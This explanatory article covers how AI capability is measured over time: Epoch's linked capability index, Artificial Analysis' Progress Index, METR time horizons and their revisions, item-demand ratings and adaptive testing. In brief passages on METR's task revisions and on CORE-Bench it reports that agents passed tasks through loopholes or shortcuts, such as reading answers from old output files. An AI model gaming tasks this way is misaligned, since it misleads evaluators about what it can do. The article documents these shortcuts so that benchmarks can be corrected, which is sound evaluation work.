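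1. M's capability is 2.20 above the difficulty of the easy benchmark and 0.85 below that of the hard one, so the hard benchmark is about 3.0 units harder.
2. A's capability is 0.4 above the difficulty of the easy benchmark.
3. B's capability equals the difficulty of the hard benchmark, which puts B about 2.6 units above A.

For the same reason, linking tests removes the ceiling on scores. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reading, but harder benchmarks separate them. A linked scale continues upwards as long as someone keeps adding harder benchmarks and some models take both old and new ones. Epoch AI points out that the method also needs no new test runs or human votes, because it combines existing results.

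### The data and the fit

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible model-benchmark pairs. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and the rest from outside sources whose set-ups vary. To make sure the benchmarks overlapped, the team left out any model with scores on three or fewer of them.

The team then used a standard least-squares program. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts these values to minimize the sum of squared errors in the predicted scores, with a penalty that discourages extreme values. The fit takes a few seconds. The equation contains no dates or information about computing power, yet the estimated capability of the best models rises by a fairly steady 0.55 units a year.

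The fitted curves account for 86% of the variation in scores, and a typical prediction is off by about 10 percentage points. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, which accounted for 87%. These results are too close to tell which shape is right, but the choice affects how far apart the models are on the scale.

### Why someone has to fix the origin and the unit

The predicted scores depend only on α(C − D), so many sets of values fit equally well. If α is 2, C is 3 and D is 2, the product is 2 and the predicted score is 88%. Adding 10 to both C and D leaves the product at 2, and so does multiplying C and D by 10 while dividing α by 10. The benchmark results can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so the evaluator has to choose both.

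Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which corresponds to a predicted WinoGrande score of 93%. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, which corresponds to 83%. The estimates changed very little when the team used other benchmarks to fix the scale.

Few people have an intuition for WinoGrande scores, so the public version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses two well-known models as anchors. It assigns 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, which sets both the origin and the unit. The exact model version matters because Anthropic released one Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and a better one under the same name that October.

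The two middle columns below are illustrative. They convert the capabilities in Ho and colleagues' paper, first with the June model set to 130 and then with the October model set to that score. The last column lists Epoch AI's published scores, which come from newer data and a different fitting method.

| Model | Capability in the paper | Illustration: June Sonnet = 130 | Illustration: October Sonnet = 130 | Published ECI |
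|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 119.1 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 125.3 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 133.8 | 130 | 134.3 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 145.9 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

With the June model as the anchor, 20 points cover 0.84 units of capability, so one unit equals 23.8 points. GPT-4 is 0.21 units below the anchor and scores 125. With the October model as the anchor, the same 20 points cover only 0.68 units, so one unit equals 29.4 points. GPT-4 is now 0.37 units below the anchor and scores 119.

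The choice of anchor changes the size of every gap. GPT-5 leads GPT-4 by 25 points with the June model as the anchor and by 31 with the October one, and annual progress of 0.55 units becomes 13 points on the first scale and 16 on the second. But the ratio between any two gaps stays the same. The October Sonnet is about 35% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on either scale.

The published scores are close to the version with the June model, which Epoch AI uses. The effort setting of the other anchor, GPT-5, also matters, because the paper's figure of 2.65 is for high effort, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set the medium version at 150.

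### The current rules of the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI now calculates the index from 41 benchmarks, including old ones, such as MMLU and HellaSwag, that current models have saturated. It keeps these so that the scale also covers early models.

Epoch AI counts a model as qualifying only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalisation. Scores near the floor or ceiling carry little information. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified calculation for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems. A model that scores 50% has an estimated ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while one that scores 95% has an estimated ECI of 176 ± 4. Once a model qualifies, Epoch AI also uses its scores below 10% and above 90%.

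The slopes show how long each benchmark can stay useful. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, so they would cross that range in about a year on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. WeirdML can therefore link models that are further apart, though it separates models near 145 less sharply than ARC-AGI does.

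Epoch AI has replaced the paper's least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which estimates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates as one reason for the change. A model's published ECI is the average of its plausible values, with an interval that contains 90% of them. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are defined as 130 and 150, so every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

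The new method has its own weakness, which is that its distribution can't produce a score of exactly 100%. Epoch AI enters such scores as 99.9% instead. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects that this choice affects the results. It could do so because the log-odds of 99.9% are 6.9, while those of 99% are 4.6. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the equation converts these to capabilities 33 and 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty. A model's other scores reduce the effect, but a perfect score should count only as a lower limit on capability.

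Epoch AI refits all the data together every time it updates the index, so a new result can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and, with it, the scores of old models that nobody has retested. Epoch AI expects these shifts to be slight. GPT-5.6 Sol may be an example. Its score is 161.06 in one of Epoch AI's tables and 162 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but the cause of the difference isn't clear.

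The alternative is to freeze old scores and use them to place new benchmarks and models, which educational testers call fixed-parameter calibration. Published scores then never change, but any errors in them remain and affect later scores. Refitting corrects old errors as evidence comes in, but it also changes published scores. Anyone who cites an ECI score should therefore give the date, and anyone who compares two models should take both scores from the same update.

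Epoch AI says it may also revisit the anchors, though it plans to try to keep Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 as it adds benchmarks. Moving them would recentre the scale, as happened with the SAT in 1995, but top scores would remain distinguishable because ECI has no maximum. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

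### Why new benchmarks look too hard

Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on a new, hard benchmark, so nearly all its scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. These scores show that the benchmark is hard for current models, but they are weak evidence of how much better a model would have to be to reach 50%.

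Suppose two models with capabilities of 2.3 and 2.5 score 2% and 3% on a new benchmark. Two scores are just enough to calculate the benchmark's slope and difficulty, which come to about 2.1 and 4.2. If the stronger model had scored 4% instead, the slope would be 3.6 and the difficulty 3.4. A change of one percentage point in one model's score, which is half a task on a 50-task benchmark, moves the estimated difficulty by 0.8 units, or almost a year and a half of progress at the frontier.

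Errors in a benchmark's estimated slope, α, don't cancel out. A score of 2% has log-odds of −3.9, so the benchmark's difficulty is 3.9/α above the model's capability. If the true slope is 2, that distance is 1.95. An estimated slope of 3 gives a distance of 1.3, and an estimated slope of 1 gives 3.9. The two slope estimates are equally far from the true value, but the average of the two distances is 2.6, which is a third too high.

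Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty can make the first model to do well on it look more capable than it is. Suppose the estimated difficulty is 4.2 and the true difficulty is 3.4. A model that scores 50% would seem to have a capability of 4.2, unless its results on other benchmarks corrected the estimate. As more models reach the middle of the curve, the slope becomes clearer and a refit lowers the estimated difficulty. A maintainer can speed this up by including some easier tasks in a new benchmark, so that several current models score well above zero from the start.

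### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

The Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched on 27 October 2026 alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index, is also a linked scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory (IRT) estimate of general capability across the company's evaluations. If every model scores 15% on a new, hard test, a weighted average like the Intelligence Index falls for all of them. But an IRT fit can attribute the low scores to the test's difficulty, because the same models' results on other tests haven't changed.

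The company now uses the Intelligence Index for charts of current models, such as the best from each developer or country, and the Progress Index for charts that run over time, including those that compare open-weights with proprietary models. The Progress Index also provides the thresholds for charts of price and speed, which show what it costs to reach a given level of capability. Each threshold has to represent the same level of capability throughout the chart. On the Intelligence Index, the top score would have passed 60 in 2025 and then dropped back below it in January 2026, when the tests changed.

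This resembles NAEP's pair of assessments, with one measure for the present and one for the trend. But NAEP pays for a separate trend test, while Artificial Analysis can calculate both indexes from results it already has. Retired tests can still contribute to the Progress Index, even if the company no longer runs them on new models, as long as they share some models with later tests. Those shared models link the retired tests to the later tests, and through them to the newest models.

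AA-Briefcase, a set of business projects in the Intelligence Index, also needs its own anchor. Its ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, with GPT-5.5 at medium effort fixed at 1,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company converts each rating to a score by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. It freezes each model's rating when the model joins the Index, but says it may change the reference values as models improve. Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of ECI, which needs scores between 0 and 1.

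### How errors add up along a chain of links

GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2 are 48 points apart on ECI, and most benchmarks that can separate one of them from its rivals can't do the same for the other. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, the equation predicts scores of about 2% for GPT-4 and 99.8% for Claude Fable 5.2. Comparisons between them therefore depend largely on a chain of intermediate benchmarks and models. Critics can object that the chain is only as reliable as its overlaps, and that a continuous scale may hide how weak some of those overlaps are.

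Suppose each link covers 5 points of progress and has a random error of 2 points, independent of the errors in other links. The squares of independent errors add, so nine links have a combined error of √(9 × 2²), or 6 points. Suppose also that every link overstates progress by 1 point, for instance because new benchmarks are rated as harder than they are. These errors all go in the same direction, so over nine links they add up to 9 points.

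| Links | True distance | Random error | Random error as share of distance | Systematic error | Systematic error as share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 40% | 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 45 | 6 | 13% | 9 | 20% |

As the chain gets longer, the random error grows in points but shrinks as a share of the distance, while the systematic error stays at 20% of the distance. Errors in the unit are worse because they multiply. If each of four links stretches the unit by 5%, the last part of the scale is stretched by about 22%.

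One bad link can outweigh all the others. If eight links each have an error of 2 points and the ninth has an error of 10, the total error is 11.5 points, compared with 6 if all nine had an error of 2. A link may be that weak because only one model connects the two benchmarks, or because the connecting models all score near 0% on one of them. Comparisons between models on the same side of the weak link remain reliable, but any comparison across it is uncertain, even if both models have taken dozens of tests.

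Anthropic's internal version of ECI shows how a lack of overlap can limit a linked scale. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and uses about 300 models, mostly from the public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Although the two scales share a method and many models, few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so the internal scores aren't directly comparable with the published index.

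Epoch AI's published intervals suggest how much uncertainty grows with distance from the anchors. GPT-5.1, which scores 149.6, almost the same as GPT-5, has a 90% interval 2.3 points wide. The interval is 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5 (162.5), 9.3 for GPT-4 (126.2) and 17.8 for LLaMA-7B (96.0), an early model from Meta. Part of the difference probably comes from how many informative scores each model has. These intervals cover random error under Epoch AI's assumptions, but wouldn't reveal a systematic error that affected every link.

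Defenders of linking can reply that the benchmarks form a network, not a single chain. In Ho and colleagues' data, the average benchmark has scores from about 35 models, and the average model has taken more than seven benchmarks. Many routes connect any two models, so random errors partly cancel when the fit combines the routes. If two independent routes each have an error of 6 points, their average has an error of about 4.

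The team's checks support this reply. When they required less overlap between benchmarks, the estimates remained similar overall, although more models had implausibly high or low scores. They also estimated the rate of progress 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time. The median estimate was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. But leaving out benchmarks at random can't reveal a fault that most of them share.

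Removing benchmarks for a specific reason can have a larger effect. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a linked scale of this type to track the quality-adjusted price of AI services. Dropping the benchmarks he had flagged for contamination left the models in almost exactly the same order, with a correlation of 0.998, but changed the distances between them. This moved his estimate of the annual change in prices by 0.49 log points, compared with a headline fall of 0.73.

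Evaluators can also repair weak links by running new tests on any old model that is still available. Human testers rarely have this option, since they can't give a new test to the schoolchildren of 1971. Benchmarks with shallow slopes are useful for repairing links because they cover a wider range of ability. Based on WeirdML's published slope and difficulty, GPT-4 should score about 18% on it and Claude Fable 5.2 about 91%, so this one test could link them directly, though not very precisely. Evaluators could then check whether the longer chain of tests gives roughly the same distance between the two models.

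## The case for a yardstick outside the models

Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' own results, so a new result can change the scores of old models. An evaluator can avoid this by measuring each task's difficulty independently of those results. A high-jump bar set at two metres stays at two metres however many athletes clear it, and one athlete's result doesn't depend on the others'. If AI tasks had a similarly fixed measure of difficulty, a maintainer could replace easy tasks with hard ones and keep the same scale.

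Education has long had such measures. The Lexile Framework, which American schools use to match children with books, computes a text's difficulty from sentence length and word frequency. For AI, the best-known yardstick is how long people take to do the same task.

### Human working time as a measure of difficulty

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on its tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen say each task typically gets about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate.

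Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

P is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

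P / (1 − P) = (h / t)^β

This is the item response curve with ln h as ability and ln t as difficulty, except that difficulty is measured with a stopwatch instead of estimated from the models' answers.

In early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Its figures imply a slope of roughly 0.6, which gives these predictions:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
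|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10.2 | 91% |
| 1.2 hours | 4.0 | 80% |
| 12 hours | 1.0 | 50% |
| 48 hours | 0.44 | 30% |

METR also publishes the 80% horizon, which is 1.2 hours here. METR (2026) points out that it is not an independent measurement, because the curve has only two parameters. Better results on very long tasks can therefore flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon.

METR fits h and β for each model using only that model's results, so adding new models doesn't change the old models' horizons. The unit is also easy to understand, since a reader who has never heard of WinoGrande or log-odds knows what "twelve hours of an engineer's work" means.

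Time horizons are easy to misread, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses several common mistakes. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person is assumed to be new to the project, like a freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the code. The 50% success rate applies across tasks of a given length, not to each task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

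### The January 2026 revision

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. By January 2026 the best models were succeeding on most of its tasks, and METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. The revision directly tested human time as a yardstick outside the models. If human time fully captures difficulty, new tasks should make the horizons more precise without systematically raising or lowering them.

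The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and changed 53 of those it kept, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could pass by exploiting a loophole. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

METR re-tested 14 of the 33 models that had horizons on the old suite. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR skipped others because they were far behind the leading models when they came out and were unlikely to affect the trend. The table shows seven of the re-tested models.

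| Model | Old horizon, minutes (95% interval) | New horizon, minutes (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
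| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The additional long tasks made the estimates more precise. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its horizon to 2.3 times. But the horizons of the two oldest models in the table also fell while those of the newer ones rose, so GPT-5's horizon went from 16 times that of the November 2023 GPT-4 to 59 times. For models since 2023, the doubling time of the leading horizon shortened from 165 days to 131.

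METR notes that most new estimates lie within the old intervals, and in the table only the one for the November 2023 GPT-4 falls outside. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because those intervals allow for a completely new draw of tasks, while 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating the pool without a rigid rule for selecting tasks.

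For the period from 2019, METR found the same doubling time as before, about 196 days, by combining the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones for later models. This assumes that tasks that take humans the same amount of time are equally difficult in both suites. The fall in GPT-4's estimates is a reason to doubt that assumption for weak models.

### New tasks or new software?

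In the same revision, METR switched its testing software from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, a widely used framework from the UK AI Security Institute. A new set-up can shift scores by itself, as NAEP's new booklets did in 1986. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR tested three models in all four combinations of old and new. The horizons are in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
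|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon hardly changed. For o3, switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered the horizon by 17% on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks raised it by 23% under Vivaria and 53% under Inspect, so the tasks explain its overall rise. The cause is less clear for GPT-4o, because either change alone cut its horizon by about a third.

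METR ran two more models under both Vivaria and Inspect, using only the old tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a longer time horizon under Inspect (164 minutes, against 122 under Vivaria), while Opus 4.5 had a slightly shorter one (270 against 289). Some of these differences are due to chance, because a model does not succeed on exactly the same tasks in every run. In a task-by-task comparison, only GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria.

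METR concluded that the software accounted for a relatively small share of the changes, and the evidence mostly supports this. METR had tested a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with Vivaria before that model was withdrawn, so Inspect probably did not contribute to the 35% fall. But METR published no breakdown of the software's effect for the November 2023 version or for GPT-5, the two models whose results changed most.

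### Failures on easy tasks can lengthen the horizon

As models get closer to solving every task in the suite, their estimated time horizons depend more on the shape of the fitted curve. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fit, which had penalized steep slopes and made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

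In the same analysis, Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed all of those failures to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. This happened because the logistic curve treats failures on very easy tasks as almost impossible. Fitting even a few of them requires a shallower curve, which takes longer to fall to 50%, while removing them allows a steeper one. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

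METR tried other curves, including some that allow for occasional failures on any task. Reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The version that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used the same slope for all models.

A few tasks can matter as much as the curve. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out changed most horizons by 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Five machine-learning research tasks accounted for nearly all of that difference. METR suspects that the result reflects how much a handful of long tasks can sway the estimate, rather than contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on similar tasks elsewhere.

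### How reliable are the human times?

People work at very different speeds. METR calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Its standard analysis treats these times as exact.

Random errors of this size inflate the horizons of the best models, because the tasks with the longest recorded times include a disproportionate number whose times happen to be too high. A model that solves these tasks gets credit for longer tasks than it really did. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the times, watching how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. Correcting for it might reduce the leading horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A cruder check, which capped every task at eight hours, reduced them by 10–15%.

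Leaving out failed human attempts biases the times in the other direction. If three people finish a task in two hours and a fourth gives up after six, METR records two hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for these failures and found that horizons rose by 28–47%. Because the two faults bias the times in opposite directions, correcting only one could give a figure further from the truth than METR's uncorrected one.

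ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the results, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. For instance, if METR had hired unusually fast workers, every horizon would be too short by that factor. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between any two of them.

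An error that differs between short and long tasks would not cancel like this. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. Suppose those people were twice as fast as the others and worked only on tasks of several hours. A model with a measured horizon of 12 hours would then have a true horizon of 24 hours, while GPT-4's would stay at about 4 minutes. The gap between the two models would be 8.5 doublings instead of 7.5, and the true doubling time would be about 12% shorter than the measured one.

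### Where longer tasks are not harder

Even exact human times would be a poor yardstick if they didn't correspond to what models find difficult. Fithian and Nguyen's October 2026 re-analysis separated the two quantities in three steps:

1. Estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the results, with an IRT model.
2. Fit a curve that converts human time into this estimated difficulty.
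3. Find the human time whose predicted difficulty gives a model a 50% chance. That time is its horizon.

METR's method in effect assumes that the conversion curve is a straight line in the logarithm of time. Fithian and Nguyen let the curve bend but not slope downwards, which revealed the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. On all 12 measures, their horizons predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than a version of METR's did. The improvement was concentrated among six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual models it was too small to be certain.

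On that stretch, a slight gain in ability can raise a model's horizon from 4 minutes to 15, which appears on METR's chart as nearly two doublings. Both GPT-4 versions that METR re-tested in January have horizons in this range, which may be one reason their horizons shifted so much when the tasks changed.

Human time also leaves much of the difficulty of individual tasks unexplained. If it fully determined a model's chance of success, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task would have been all passes or all failures. The actual share was 83%, so models mostly either can or can't do a given task, regardless of its length.

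Fithian and Nguyen then plotted the estimated abilities without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems a good record of general ability on its suite, but a less dependable guide to the exact length of task a model can manage. On this reading, the human times label the axis, and most of the information about how far apart the models are comes from their results across all the tasks.

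Within software, human time still predicts difficulty well overall. Fithian and Nguyen cite two studies that found a much weaker relationship elsewhere, one by METR on understanding videos and a 2026 study of a broad range of labour-market tasks. They also see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than the present ones. The curve could flatten again at 50 hours, or steepen, and METR's standard fit would not detect it. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found a similar problem with the trend over time. Four reasonable models fitted the revised data about equally well and agreed about past progress, but gave very different forecasts.

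### Rating what each item demands

Human time reduces difficulty to one number, but a task can take a long time because it needs rare knowledge, careful reasoning or just a lot of typing. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate these demands separately in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their system, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), has 18 scales covering abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five areas of knowledge, and general features such as how unusual the item is. One of the scales, volume, rises with the time a competent person would need, so ADeLe includes something close to METR's yardstick.

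Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to an open-ended top level called 5+. A rubric describes each level with examples, and GPT-4o uses the rubrics to rate each item. The team rated about 16,000 items from 20 existing benchmarks this way and used them to profile 15 models.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the evaluator selects the items for which that scale's demand is dominant, calculates the success rate at each level and fits a logistic curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Suppose a model solves 90% of the items at level 2 for logical reasoning, 70% at level 3, 40% at level 4 and 15% at the top level, treated as 5. The log-odds of success fall by about 1.3 per level and reach zero at about 3.7, which is the model's score. The evaluator leaves out items dominated by other demands because a model might fail an item rated 2 for reasoning only because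 it requires level-5 chemistry.

Like METR's horizons, these scores do not change when new models arrive, because the ratings come from the item and the rubric, and each curve uses a single model's answers. A predictor trained on the ratings also forecast success on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks better than predictors that worked directly from the items' text.

This yardstick still depends partly on a model, because GPT-4o rates the items. If a maintainer replaced GPT-4o with a rater that consistently placed items half a level higher, every ability score would rise by about half a level. The maintainer can correct for this by storing the old ratings and having both raters assess some of the same items, which applies linking to raters instead of test-takers. GPT-4o may also misjudge the demands of items it cannot solve.

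The top level creates a harder problem. A difficult graduate exam question and an unsolved research problem may both belong in 5+, although they differ greatly in difficulty. Once a model solves most of the top-level items, the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the last rating, at a point that depends on the assumed slope. With a slope of 1.3, a model that solves 85% of the items at level 5 would score about 6.3, and one that solves 95% would score about 7.3. If the maintainers then added harder items to the same level, both scores would drop even though neither model had changed. The maintainers could instead divide 5+ into new levels with distinct descriptions and leave the lower ratings as they are, but they would still have to find items hard enough to fill the new levels.

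### A fixed scale still runs out of tasks

In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described METR's revised task suite as nearly saturated. None of its tasks takes longer than 30 hours, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

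For example, under the formula, two models with horizons of 50 and 100 hours and the same slope of 0.6 would succeed on 91% and 94% of one-hour tasks, and on 58% and 67% of 30-hour tasks. With one attempt per task and independent errors, an evaluator would need about 670 one-hour tasks to tell the models apart with 95% confidence, or about 190 tasks of 30 hours. METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

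Timing people on long tasks also takes a lot of work. Four 30-hour attempts at each of 190 tasks would take 22,800 hours, more than 11 years of full-time work for one person. The tasks might be too easy for new models by the time the measurements were finished. Evaluators can use expert estimates instead, as METR did for most of its longest tasks, but the yardstick then depends on judgement at the task lengths that matter for new models.

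METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the tasks behind the original horizons had taken people eight hours or less, and that METR needed to build more tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, who works at METR, doubted that this would be enough. She pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, though imperfectly, when such projects would take a person weeks or months. She thought her colleagues might struggle to create similar tasks that could measure the agents' true horizons.

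According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November report by Kinniment and colleagues extended the measurements to more open-ended tasks and to tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that depend on judgement than at coding. They did poorly on tasks such as designing AI evaluations and grading philosophical arguments.

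Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests. However, completion time is a less useful measure of difficulty for such tests. A programming task ends when the code passes its tests, so the time to finish it has a clear meaning. A person can grade a philosophical argument badly in five minutes or well in an afternoon, so an evaluator has to decide how good the grading must be before using the time it takes to measure difficulty.

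## The case for getting more information from existing tests

The argument for getting more information from existing tests is that maintainers discard them too early. Building a harder test can be slow, and timing people on enough 30-hour tasks, for example, would take METR years of paid work. Before building one, a maintainer can look for information that the current test produces but its scores leave out. A pass or fail is a single bit, while the transcript behind it, which records the model's reasoning, messages and tool use, may run to thousands of words. An average score also counts every item equally, although some items are much more informative about ability than others.

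In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue against the usual practice, which they call "retire-and-replace". They studied CORE-Bench Hard, on which an AI agent must rerun a published paper's code and report a result. From the agents' logs, they identified 15 errors in the tasks and 20 tasks that an agent could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from an old output file. These faults had been hard to find while agents were too weak to reach them.

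On a corrected version with 39 tasks, the best agents scored between 97% and 100% but differed in other ways. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high effort both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two harnesses, but the results differed between harnesses on 12 of the 39 tasks. Such findings help a buyer choose an agent, but they don't show which agent could do harder work, because cost and consistency don't measure ability.

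### Choosing each item to suit the model

Evaluators can estimate ability more precisely by choosing items better. In computerised adaptive testing, which some medical and nursing exams use, a program picks each question according to the candidate's earlier answers. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, adapted this to language models. They first fitted the two-parameter item response curve to the results of 102 models, which gave every item a difficulty b and a discrimination a. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, then tests a new model in a repeating cycle:

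1. Estimate the model's ability from its answers so far.
2. Calculate the information, a²P(1 − P), that each unused item would provide at that ability.
3. Give the model the most informative item, then return to step 1 until it has answered a set number.

Suppose a bank has four items, and the evaluator starts by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first estimate of the model's ability is therefore 0.

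| Item | Difficulty b | Discrimination a | Information at 0 | After a wrong answer to B (−0.40) | After a right answer to B (0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | used | used |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| D | 1.5 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

Item B is the most informative at an ability of 0, so the model gets B first. If it answers correctly, the new estimate is the ability θ at which the evidence from the answer, 1 − P, equals the pull of the starting assumption, θ. Solving 1 − P = θ gives 0.40.

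With the model's ability estimated at 0.40 after it solves B, the most informative next item is D, although the model has only a 10% chance of solving it. A right answer would raise the estimate to 1.35, and a wrong one would lower it only to 0.27. If the model had failed B, its estimate would have been −0.40 and its next item would have been A.

Adaptive testing also lets maintainers cover a wide range of ability by keeping very easy and very hard items in the bank without running all of them on every model. Suppose a bank has 1,000 items with difficulties spread evenly from −4 to 4 and discrimination a = 1. For a model in the middle of that range, the 250 items nearest its ability provide about 48% of the total information.

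### Results during training

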